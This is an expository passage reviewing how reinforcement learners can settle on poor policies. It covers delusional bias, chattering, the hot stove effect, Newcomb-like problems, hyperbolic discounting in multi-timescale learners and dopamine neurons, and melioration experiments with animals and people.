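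Lu and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the best policy the formula allows, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. But the proof requires a table of values for every state, which the formula was meant to replace. The algorithm must also check repeatedly whether any weights produce a given combination of actions, which is easy for a linear formula but NP-hard for a neural network.

In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) used Atari video games to test a remedy that needs less computation. During training, they penalised the learner whenever its new estimates favoured different actions from those its earlier updates had assumed. They also trained several sets of estimates side by side and kept the most promising. Retraining only the last layer of existing networks with this method raised scores by an average of 189 per cent over 59 games, though a few very large gains account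 for much of that. Compared with networks that had the same extra training without the penalty, the method gained at least 10 per cent in 16 games and 1 to 10 per cent in 19, made little difference in 16 and did worse in 8. Delusional bias therefore seems to occur in practice, but removing some of it often has little effect on scores.

Another option is to adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. *PC-PG* (2020) gives an example in which such a method finds a good policy even though its features represent the values poorly.

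### Policies that never settle

Approximation can also keep a learner from settling on any policy. Suppose a gardener uses either one bag of fertiliser or two each season. One bag gives a reward of 1, and two bags damage the plants and give −1. The learner has a single weight w, the supposed benefit per bag, so it values one bag at w and two bags at 2w. It chooses at random one season in ten, and after each season it updates

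w ← w + α × (number of bags) × (reward − estimate)

If w is positive, the learner prefers two bags and gets mostly bad results, which pull w toward −0.48. Once w is negative, one bag looks less harmful than two, so the learner switches and gets mostly good results, which pull w toward 0.74. As the learning rate shrinks, w converges to 0, but the preferred action keeps changing. The learner prefers two bags in about 31 per cent of seasons and earns an average of 0.33, compared with 0.9 if it always preferred one bag. A table with two entries, one for each action, would have solved the problem.

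*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, calls this behavior, in which the weights converge while the policy oscillates, chattering. In 1999 Sutton put explaining such behavior in SARSA first in a list of open theoretical questions. He thought a learner that chatters near a good policy could be perfectly satisfactory, but nobody knew how good the policies would be.

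*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) answers the question for linear formulas by dividing the possible weights into regions, one for each policy the learner might prefer. Within each region, the updates pull the weights toward a fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the learner can settle there, whether the policy is good or bad. If two neighbouring regions each have their fixed point on the other's side of the border, the weights can get stuck on the border, where the two pulls cancel out. In the gardening example, the border is at w = 0.

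One of Gopalan and Thoppe's examples has two states, two actions and a formula that can express the true values exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, close to the best policy. One converged to the best policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third ended up switching between two bad policies. In a different example, the learner always ends up with the worst of the four deterministic policies. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that a Q-learner with a table can't fail in any of these ways.

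It is less clear how often chattering persists. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) found that it eventually disappeared from SARSA in experiments with shrinking learning rates, although earlier work had claimed it would only slow down. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studies how the preferred actions of deep networks change during training, and argues that this kind of oscillation is unlikely to be the cause, because such networks should have enough capacity to fit any value function reasonably well.

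One proposed repair is to let the probability of each action change smoothly with its estimate, so that the learner's behavior doesn't jump when two estimates cross. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, report that a suitable smooth rule keeps the weights from growing without limit. But they prove that the learner may still settle on either of two different sets of weights, even if its formula can express the true values exactly. In ten runs from the same starting weights, nine reached the same set and the tenth reached the other. They conclude that guaranteeing convergence requires far more structure than a good formula provides.

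### Risks that the learner stops taking

A learner with a perfect table can go wrong if it stops exploring. Suppose a safe option always pays 5, and a risky one pays 0 or 12 with equal probability, averaging 6. A learner whose only goal is reward should take the risky option every time. Suppose it knows what the safe option pays and takes the risky one until the average of its risky payoffs falls below 5. It then takes the safe option from that point on, so it never gets the further risky payoffs that could correct its estimate.

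Half of all such learners get 0 on their first try and never choose the risky option again. Others win once and then lose twice, which brings their average down to 4. Within five tries, 11 out of 16 have switched to the safe option for good, so someone watching them would conclude that they dislike risk.

Bad luck can have a lasting effect because a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the error.

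Some exploration may not be enough to stop a learner from avoiding a risky option that pays more on average. Suppose the learner judges the risky option only by its latest payoff and chooses at random one time in ten. It takes the risky option 95 per cent of the time after a payoff of 12, but only 5 per cent of the time after a payoff of 0. Since it must take the risky option again to replace the memory, a bad memory lasts 19 times as long as a good one on average. The learner therefore takes the risky option in 9.5 per cent of its choices and earns about 5.1 per choice, when it could earn 5.95 by always preferring the risky option. Exploring forever with a shrinking learning rate would fix this, as the convergence theorem implies.

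Denrell (2007) develops a formal theory of the effect in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*. A learner may also develop the opposite bias and overvalue an option that usually yields a little more than the safe one but occasionally yields far less. Denrell also finds that learners take more risks if they can see the rewards they would have received from the options they didn't choose, because they can then correct an estimate that is too low without choosing the option again.

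But avoiding an option after bad luck is not always a mistake. Denrell shows that even a risk-neutral chooser who learns optimally may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. Trying an option reduces the chooser's reward if the option turns out to be poor, and what the chooser learns from it is less useful when few choices remain.

For example, suppose an unfamiliar option pays either 10 or 0. It is equally likely to be good, paying 10 six times in ten, or poor, paying 10 four times in ten. The alternative is a certain 5. If the first try pays 0, the chance that the option is good falls to 40 per cent, and its expected payoff falls to 4.8. With five or fewer choices left, the best plan is to take the certain 5 from then on, even though the unfamiliar option may well be the better one. With six choices left, trying it again gives a slightly higher expected total.

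A rational chooser may therefore avoid the risky option and never find out that it was wrong to do so. The simple learner avoids it more readily than a rational chooser would, because it gives up after one payoff of 0 however many choices it has left.

### Preferences that depend on the last payoff

*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) shows that forgetting can lead a learner to break the axioms of expected utility theory. Perepelitsa's simplest learner gives each gamble a strength equal to its average payoff. After each choice, it adds the payoff it received to the chosen gamble's strength, and it forgets that payoff after the next choice. It chooses each gamble with a probability proportional to the exponential of its strength. Perepelitsa counts a gamble as preferred if the learner chooses it more than half the time in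 the long run.

Suppose the learner can have 1 for certain or an equal chance of 0 and 2. These have the same average, so after a payoff of x it switches to the other option with probability 1/(1 + eˣ). It leaves the certain option 27 per cent of the time and the gamble 31 per cent of the time on average (50 per cent after a 0 and 12 per cent after a 2), so it ends up choosing the certain option slightly more often. If the payoffs are losses, the learner slightly prefers an equal chance of 0 and −2 to a certain −1. Many people similarly avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

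The same learner violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition:

| Option A | Option B | How often the learner chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 80% chance of 4 | 64% |
| 20% chance of 3 | 16% chance of 4 | 49.8% |

Each option in the second row gives an 80 per cent chance of nothing and a 20 per cent chance of the matching option in the first row, so an expected-utility maximiser would prefer the same option in both rows. This learner switches from A to B, although its preference for B is extremely weak.

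Perepelitsa also proves that there are gambles X, Y and Z such that the learner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This can happen because how often the learner leaves a gamble depends on the average of the alternative as well as on the gamble itself, so a gamble has no fixed score across comparisons.

A longer memory fixes most of this. As the number of remembered payoffs grows, random variation averages out and the learner comes to rank gambles by their average payoffs. Even with a short memory, the learner never prefers a gamble to one that is better in every respect. Perepelitsa did not test the model on data. Unlike an ordinary Q-learner, the model's learner knows the average of every gamble from the start and never revises it.

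### Newcomb's problem

Some environments respond to what an agent is disposed to do as well as what it does. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

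One argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the one. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a problem for a reinforcement learner. The predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee the result of a random choice. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The transparent box always holds 5.

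| Probability of taking one box (p) | One box pays on average | Both boxes pay on average | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If a policy takes one box with probability p, one box pays 10p on average and both pay 10p + 5, so the policy earns 5 + 5p on average. The best policy is therefore to always take one box. But a Q-learner compares actions, and under any policy taking both boxes pays 5 more. It therefore takes both more and more often, and its earnings fall from 10 to 5 as it learns.

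In the addict's problem, which looked similar, a learner could have done well by recording its past choices, because the rewards depended on them. No record of the past would help here, because the reward depends on the probabilities themselves.

Self-driving cars may face a milder version of this problem. Bell and colleagues imagine testing a careful and an aggressive driving style on randomly chosen days, so that other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving might do better in this test. But once people know that the cars are always careful, they may cut the cars off more often, which would reduce the advantage.

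### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, one whose chosen actions are best given that the learner follows that policy. They assume that the learner eventually almost always takes the action it values most, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If such a learner converged to a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank another action higher and it would change its policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy had converged.

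In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring could settle on taking one box, because it might never discover that taking both pays more for any given prediction. Too little exploration can therefore earn the learner more, which is rare.

Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions vary continuously with the learner's probabilities, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects the man to be. The reward is 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the man stays with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. Only p = 0.5 is ratifiable, because at any other p the city he is less likely to choose has the higher expected reward. It is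 also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

An ε-greedy learner can't choose between the two cities with equal probability, because it always prefers one of them. If it chooses at random one time in ten, it goes to its preferred city 95 per cent of the time, and Death usually finds it there. It earns an average reward of 0.95 and keeps changing which city it prefers.

Softmax learners, which choose with probabilities that depend smoothly on their estimates, can do better. In a variant of the problem, being caught in Aleppo is worth 5, and the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time. Simulated softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

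Even these learners fail in Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions a third of the time. The rewards drive the learner away from that policy. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the three actions give rewards of about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner chooses the first even more often. Further from the ratifiable policy, each action gives a high reward only when the learner often chooses the next one, with the first following the third. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the third action gives a reward of 0.8 and the others 0.1. The learner therefore moves to the third action, which raises the reward for the second, and then moves to the second and back to the first. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

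They suspect that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, a simpler game in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Their simulations support this, but they have no proof.

A learner could avoid this failure by assigning values to whole policies. If it tried each policy for a while, it would record 10 for "always take one box" and 5 for "always take both". Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners settle on the best policy they consider. But judging policies one at a time can take a lot of experience, as it did for Allen and Carroll's simulated savers.

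### Is taking both boxes a failure?

A learner that earns 5 when it could earn 10 has failed by the usual standard of reinforcement learning. Evidential decision theorists agree, because they hold that one should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and taking one box is good news about what is inside.

Causal decision theorists think an action should be judged only by its effects. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so they think the learner is right to take both. They can accept that agents who take one box end up richer, but they blame this on a predictor that rewards irrational choices. They can also accept that, before the predictor makes its forecast, an agent would benefit from becoming someone who takes one box, since that would affect the forecast. Strotz's precommitment had the same purpose, but a learner that stores values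 only for actions can't put a value on a commitment.

Whether a rational choice must be ratifiable is also in dispute. Bell and colleagues take no side. In their examples, the best policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem.

A Q-learner doesn't consistently follow either evidential or causal decision theory. In the more common version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, which the agent can't reduce by tossing a coin. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 6, so a Q-learner will learn to take one box. Evidential theorists recommend this choice, while causal theorists consider it a mistake.

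## Computational models of how learners discount time

People and animals often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far away, but take the smaller one when it is near. An ordinary Q-learner can't reverse its preference like this, but several temporal-difference learners with different discount factors can if they choose together. Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the discounting is for. Some agents with the same discount curve have good reasons to discount that way, and they never abandon a plan.

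### One learner made of many

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a simulated animal out of many small learners. Each has its own γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its own table of values. To choose, the animal adds up the values the learners give each option and picks each option with a probability proportional to its total.

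For one small learner, a reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. The average weight over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is a hyperbola. The first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth takes off only 9 per cent of what is left. Suppose the animal can have a reward of 1, or a reward of 2 that comes two steps later:

| Choice | Value of the 1 | Value of the 2 |
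|---|---|---|
| 1 now or 2 after two steps | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 after five steps or 2 after seven | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The learner chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 2 60 per cent of the time when the 1 is available now, but chooses the 2 60 per cent of the time when both rewards are five steps further away.

None of the small learners reverses its preference. A small learner prefers the reward of 2 to the reward of 1 if 2γ² is more than 1, which means its γ must be above 0.71. This is true of 29 per cent of them at either distance. The impatient majority loses its influence at a distance because it assigns almost no value to either reward. A small learner with γ at 0.5 values the 1 by 0.5 more than the 2 when the 1 is available now, but by only 0.016 more five steps earlier. One with γ at 0.9 values the 2 by 0.62 more when the 1 is available now, and still by 0.37 more five steps earlier. If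 every small learner's preference counted equally, regardless of its strength, the majority would choose the 1 both times and the reversal would disappear.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested their simulated animal with a procedure psychologists use on real animals. One lever gives a small reward after a fixed delay. The other gives a larger reward after a delay that the experimenter adjusts until the animal chooses both levers equally often. If the larger reward is twice the smaller and the short delay increases by one second, the long delay must increase by one second to keep an exponential discounter indifferent, but by two seconds for a hyperbolic discounter. The simulated animal followed the hyperbolic pattern, as real animals generally do. A few dozen small learners are enough to approximate hyperbolic discounting closely.

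The mix of discount factors determines how steep the curve is. A larger share of impatient learners makes it steeper, which is one way to describe the faster discounting of smokers, problem gamblers and drug users. Some mixes, such as one with many very patient and many very impatient learners, don't produce a hyperbola. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that large data sets could therefore test their model against true hyperbolic discounting. In research on forgetting, a sum of exponentials turned out to fit better than the hyperbola that researchers once thought forgetting followed.

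### Separate values for separate learners

A designer could also put the hyperbola directly into a single learner's update, but the discount then depends on how the learner divides time into states. Suppose a reward comes after ten seconds. If the learner treats the wait as one state, it multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. If it treats the same wait as ten states of one second each, it multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + 1) ten times, for a total factor of about 0.001. This is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5.

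Kurth-Nelson and Redish found the same problem when their small learners shared one table of values. At every step, the table averaged their discount factors to 0.5 before passing the value back to the previous state. With separate tables, each small learner applies its own γ at all ten steps, and the averaging happens only when the animal chooses. The reward's weight is then 1/11 however finely the learner divides the wait.

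The animal's choice also depends on what the small learners assume about later choices. Suppose the animal can take a reward of 0.2 now or go on to a later choice between 1 after five steps and 2 after seven. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it always takes the 1 if it goes on. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, the small learners update their values from what actually happens next. The average value they learn for going on is 0.17, so the animal will take the 0.2, as a sophisticated chooser would.

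If the small learners used Q-learning's update instead, each would assume that the animal will later take the reward that learner prefers. The average value of going on would then be 0.26, which is more than either reward is worth to the animal as a whole. The animal would turn down the 0.2 and end up with the 1, like a naive chooser. The small learners' expectations can't all come true, much as the values in delusional bias don't belong to any policy the learner could follow.

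The simulated animal learns its values by trial and error, but it uses a stored model of the world to work out which state each action leads to, so it is not purely model-free. A model-free version would need a Q-table for every small learner.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

The firing of midbrain dopamine neurons closely resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. If the brain contains learners with different discount factors, these neurons should differ in how steeply they discount. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found such differences in mice.

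In the first task, eight mice learned that water followed each of four odours after a different delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, which included a strong enough response to the odours. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Exponential curves fitted the responses of individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones.

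The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away keeps about 38 per cent of its value for a neuron one standard deviation above the average, and 2 per cent for a neuron one standard deviation below it. The discount factors of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated learners were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so they varied somewhat more than those of the real neurons.

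An earlier study concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think it went wrong by using responses to unannounced rewards as its measure for zero delay. These responses are typically large, which makes the curve look steeper at the start.

In the second task, a corridor on a screen moved past the mouse at a constant speed and ended in a reward after 7.35 seconds. The value of the mouse's position rises as it gets closer to the reward, but discounting reduces the prediction error at every step. If the value rises from 5 to 8, a neuron with γ at 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, and one with γ at 0.5 has an error of −1. Neurons with a high γ should therefore become more active on the way to the reward, and those with a low γ less active. Of 90 neurons in 13 mice, 53 became significantly more active and 32 significantly less.

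Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks. The discount factors they inferred from one task correlated with those from the other (r = 0.45), which suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the neuron itself.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), published in the same issue of *Nature*, examines what a population of such neurons could represent together. The supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six animals. Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores only an average of discounted reward, so a small reward soon and a large one later can have the same value. Sousa's doctoral thesis (2024) describes a learning rule that distinguishes them by estimating how likely each combination of size and delay is. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the neurons' combined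 activity contained a map of these probabilities and predicted how the animals behaved while they waited for a reward. The neurons also adjusted when rewards usually came late, so their discounting may be less fixed than the correlation across tasks suggests.

Discount rates seem to vary with location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in the striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons, discount faster toward its upper, outer part. In monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* describes one neuron with a γ of 0.66 and another, in the upper, outer part of the midbrain, with a γ of 0.

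These recordings fit the idea of many small learners, but they don't establish that each learner has its own values. Masset and colleagues could explain the corridor data about equally well whether they assumed that the neurons share one set of values or contribute to separate sets. According to Kurth-Nelson and Redish's argument, the animal's discounting would stay hyperbolic over a chain of states only if each learner had its own values.

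The link to behavior is also uncertain. Masset and colleagues used how much a mouse licked in anticipation of the reward as a measure of the animal's own discounting, but this didn't correlate with the discount factors of individual neurons. In an account by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Masset says the next step is to find out how the brain uses these signals in real decisions. The delays lasted only a few seconds, so the results don't explain why someone would discount money over weeks or years.

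### When a hyperbola is not a mistake

Masset and colleagues point out that non-exponential discounting can be optimal in an uncertain environment. Suppose γ is the probability that both rewards in the earlier example will still be available after one more step. The agent doesn't know γ and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It will then weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), as the group of small learners does. It therefore prefers 1 now to 2 after two steps, but 2 after seven steps to 1 after five.

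But this agent learns from waiting. If the rewards are still there after five steps, γ is probably high, and the chance that they will last another two steps has risen from 1/3 to 6/8. The reward of 2 is then worth 1.5, so the agent keeps waiting, as it had planned. The ratio of its step-seven weight to its step-five weight was also 6/8 at the start, and dynamic consistency requires such ratios to stay the same. The small learners violate this requirement because they return to the same mix of discount factors at every choice, however long the animal has waited.

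An experimenter who offered each pair of delays as a separate choice couldn't tell the two agents apart. The usual evidence for preference reversals comes from separate choices like these, so some agents classified as inconsistent may be consistent.

A hyperbola also follows from maximising reward per unit of time. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, work out how much a reward is worth to an agent with this goal. They call the wait and its reward a pursuit. Let the pursuit bring a reward r after a time t, and let the agent spend a time T on other things between one such pursuit and the next, earning R in total. Its overall reward rate is (r + R)/(t + T). The pursuit is worth as much as an immediate reward that would give the same rate, which is

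(r − (R/T) × t) × T/(t + T)

The first bracket subtracts what the agent could have earned elsewhere in the same time. The second factor accounts for how the wait lengthens the whole round. In Sutlief and colleagues' example, the pursuit brings 4 units of reward after four seconds, and the agent earns 0.7 in three seconds elsewhere. The overall rate is 4.7/7 = 0.67 per second. The pursuit is worth an immediate reward of 1.31, because 1.31 received at once plus 0.7 earned over three seconds gives the same rate.

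If the agent earns nothing elsewhere, the formula becomes r/(1 + t/T), a hyperbola whose steepness depends on T, the time between pursuits. With one step between them, it is r/(1 + t), the same curve as before. Taking a reward of 1 immediately in every round earns 1 per step, while waiting two steps for a reward of 2 earns only 0.67. If every round includes five more steps of delay, the smaller reward earns 1/6 per step and the larger earns 1/4, so the agent does best by switching to the larger reward. An agent that reconsiders after those five steps will still wait for the larger reward, because those steps count toward the round whichever reward it takes.

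Sutlief and colleagues show that reward-rate maximisation also explains other patterns that researchers have treated as irrational. For example, people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. In the case above, a reward of 4 keeps 33 per cent of its value, while a reward of 8 with the same delay would keep 38 per cent. The agent gives up the same earnings elsewhere for either reward, and those earnings are a smaller share of the larger one.

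By this standard, animals still make an error when they choose between two rewards, because they take the smaller, earlier one too often. They do almost as well as possible when they can accept or refuse a single offer. In the earlier example, an animal can have four items of food after three seconds or ten items after nine. The small option yields more per second if there is no break between trials, but with a five-second break it yields 4/8 = 0.5 items per second and the large one yields 10/14 = 0.71. An animal that counted less than one of those five seconds would take the small option and get nearly a third less food than it could have.

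Sutlief and colleagues call this explanation the Malapportionment Hypothesis. They propose that animals underweight time outside a pursuit relative to time inside it. Their formula shows how an animal with this bias could still decide well whether to accept an offer. An offer is worth accepting if the first bracket is positive, which depends on the rate of reward elsewhere. If the animal knows that rate but underweights the time, it gets only the second factor wrong. That factor is always positive, so the error can change how two offers rank but not whether either is worth accepting.

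### States that get longer

The Malapportionment Hypothesis describes the error but not how a learner would come to make it. Hussain Shuler, who helped develop it, has proposed that the error results from how animals divide time into states. In the conference abstract *Rationalizing temporal decision making and the neural representation of time*, he argues that temporal-difference learning fails to reproduce the pattern of errors in people and animals when all states are equally long, but does reproduce it when each state lasts longer than the one before by a fixed proportion. He calls the theory PARSUIT, for "Pursuit-based Atomized Reinforcement of State-value Using Increasing Timesteps".

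According to the abstract, a learner with such states accepts and refuses single offers optimally and has only a small bias toward earlier rewards, but is too reluctant to abandon a pursuit it has begun. The abstract gives no equations, simulation results or comparisons with data, so readers cannot check these claims from it.

For example, suppose the states of a wait last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the learner multiplies the reward's value by γ = 0.5 once for each state, however long it lasts. A reward after seven seconds is then three states away and has a weight of 1/8, and one after 15 seconds is four states away and has a weight of 1/16. For rewards that arrive at the end of a state, the weight is 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in seconds, so a single learner with a constant γ per state produces the same hyperbola as the group of small learners.

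The example also produces the reluctance to give up. Seven seconds into the 15-second wait, the learner enters the last state. The reward is still eight seconds away, but it is only one state away and has a weight of 0.5. An identical reward in a new seven-second pursuit has a weight of only 0.125, so the learner stays, although switching would bring the reward sooner. If all states were equally long, both delays would be made up of the same kind of state and the learner would switch.

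This learner discounts by a constant γ per state, so it doesn't reverse its plans as the mixed learner does, provided it can tell the states apart. It makes mistakes because it discounts eight seconds late in a wait only as much as one second at the start.

### Where the time states come from

All these models depend on a list of states that represent the passing of time, and the modeller usually supplies it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave every small learner the same states as the simulated world. In *What is the state space of the world for real animals?*, Namboodiri (2021) objects that neuroscientists make such assumptions about how animals represent time without stating them, and that the assumptions have several problematic implications.

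Suppose a model represents the time since a tone as a chain of one-second states, and a reward usually comes four seconds after the tone. The chain is useful only because a state for the fourth second already exists when the reward arrives. But an animal that hears the tone for the first time has no reason to start timing, because it doesn't yet know that the tone predicts anything. If it timed every sight and sound, it would have an enormous number of states to learn about.

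A fixed chain can also give wrong predictions. If a reward that usually comes after four seconds comes after two, a learner that keeps moving through the chain will still expect a reward at four seconds and will have a negative prediction error when none comes. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that dopamine neurons show no corresponding dip in firing after an early reward. A model can avoid the error by letting the reward end the wait, but then the modeller has again chosen the states to fit the result.

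Namboodiri proposes describing the world as a Markov renewal process in continuous time. The world stays in each state for a variable length of time before moving to the next, and the description includes how long each stay is likely to last. The learner can then treat a wait as a single state instead of dividing it into pieces.

How a model divides a wait also affects how quickly it learns. Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated a cue that stops before the reward comes, leaving a gap with nothing to mark the time. When they represented the gap by 10 interchangeable states instead of one, the learner took longer to value the cue. With 50 states it took longer still, because each state received only a small share of the corrections. Animals also learn more slowly when there is a gap like this.

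Some researchers think the time between rewards calls for a different learning rule. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn proportionally more from each reward when rewards are further apart. If rewards are ten times further apart, animals learn ten times as much from each one, so learning takes about the same total time. The paper argues that only a retrospective model, in which the learner looks back from each reward to the cues that came before it, explains this scaling. A temporal-difference learner instead predicts forward from one state to the next.

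Defenders of temporal-difference learning have replied on both points. A conference poster listed by World Wide reports results that contradict a retrospective model but fit temporal-difference learning if the model has suitable states for the time between trials. The researchers also used temporal-difference learning to train recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next. The networks developed states much like the researchers' best hand-designed ones, so a learner may not need to be given its states in advance.

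*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces connections between dopamine neurons and cells in the striatum. It finds that the circuit itself computes a difference between successive values, with the later one multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. This is good evidence that part of the brain can carry out the temporal difference update, but the circuit doesn't determine how an animal divides a wait into the states that the update needs.

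## Experiments with people and animals

A model-free learner that treats every situation as the same state will choose whatever gives more reward now, even if this lowers all its later rewards. People and animals often do the same, but their choices alone don't show why. They may be impatient, not have noticed that the choice lowers later rewards, or have good reason to doubt that it does. Experimenters have tried to separate these explanations by changing what people know about a task and what they can gain from it.

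### Choices that lower later payoffs

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reviews about half a dozen experiments in which rats and pigeons faced this conflict. In a typical design, a pigeon has two keys. One key produces food after an unpredictable number of pecks, regardless of how the bird has divided its time. On the other, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay and stays available until the bird next pecks that key. The best plan is to work mostly on the first key and occasionally peck the second to collect any available food.

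The animals visit the second key too often. A visit after a long absence usually yields food at a high rate, so they keep returning until both keys yield about the same amount of food per unit of time spent on them. As a result, they miss between a quarter and a third of the food they could have had. In one experiment with a slightly different procedure, pigeons settled partway between this division of their time and the best one.

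In 1986, Herrnstein's group gave 17 people a similar problem. Each press of either key earned two cents, and they had ten minutes to earn as much as possible. Key 1 always made them wait two seconds less for the next choice than key 2 did. But the more often they had chosen key 1 in their last ten choices, the longer they had to wait after either key. Someone who always pressed key 1 would earn 67 per cent as much as someone who always pressed key 2. Nobody found the best policy, and more than 40 per cent chose key 1 at least nine times in ten.

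The 1993 experiments used a "money machine", a computer display with two hoppers that dropped coins. Depending on the experiment, people's recent choices changed either the value of the coins or the time they took to fall. In the conditions below, one hopper was always better by a fixed amount on the current choice, but choosing it made both hoppers worse later. The best policy was never to choose it.

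| Condition | Choices of the hopper that was better now |
|---|---|
| Choices affect coin value for the next 10 choices | 31% |
| Choices affect coin speed for the next 10 choices | 78% |
| Choices affect coin speed for the next 3 choices | 46% |
| Coin speed, with a hint that repeated choices may affect it | 73% |
| Coin speed, with a statement of which hopper speeds up both | 40% |

People did better when their choices changed a number on the screen than when they changed a delay, which people had to judge for themselves. They also did better when the effects of a choice passed quickly. This was also true in another experiment, with 64 people and a different pattern of payoffs, where people came closer to the best division of choices when payoffs depended on the last 6 choices than when they depended on the last 20.

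A model-free learner would have the same difficulty. If it kept a separate state for every sequence of recent choices, it would need 64 states for 6 choices and about a million for 20. But a person trying to work out how the machine behaved would also find the longer sequence harder, so this result doesn't identify the method of learning.

Impatience might also have produced these results. To test this, Herrnstein and colleagues told 64 people that they would gain a cent for each coin that fell in one session and lose a cent for each coin in another. In the losing session, people should want the coins to fall slowly, so the best policy is to choose the faster hopper every time, because this slows both hoppers later. An impatient person would therefore do well in that session without understanding the machine.

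People did slightly better when they were losing money, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). When the effects of a choice lasted for ten choices, the average person stayed closer to the worst policy than to the best in both sessions. Impatience may have contributed, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

People's responses to the hints are the clearest evidence that they are not purely model-free learners. A purely model-free learner chooses using only stored values, and being told how the machine works doesn't change those values, so it couldn't use a hint. People did use the hints, though not fully. Of the 12 who were told which hopper sped up both, three came close to the best policy and two still chose the wrong hopper almost every time. Some said afterwards that the payoffs had led them to disbelieve the instructions. The group with the vaguer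 hint got worse with practice, choosing the immediately faster hopper 58 per cent of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73 per cent in the last third.

Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that customs such as fixed working hours and three meals a day partly make up for this weakness. A person who follows them doesn't have to discover the later harm from overwork or overeating by trial and error.

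### Showing people the state

If people meliorate because they confuse different states, showing them the state should help. Herrnstein and colleagues showed half the people in their first experiment an arrow whose position indicated how they had divided their recent choices, but didn't explain what it meant. The arrow had no significant effect on how close they came to the best policy by the end of the session.

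Gureckis and Love (2009) tested the idea in *Short-term gains, long-term pains* with a game called Farming on Mars. The player repeatedly chooses between two robots that produce oxygen. The short-term robot always produces more on the current trial, but each choice of the long-term robot raises the output of both on later trials. Some players had a row of ten lights that showed how many times they had chosen the long-term robot in their last nine choices. They chose better than players without the lights.

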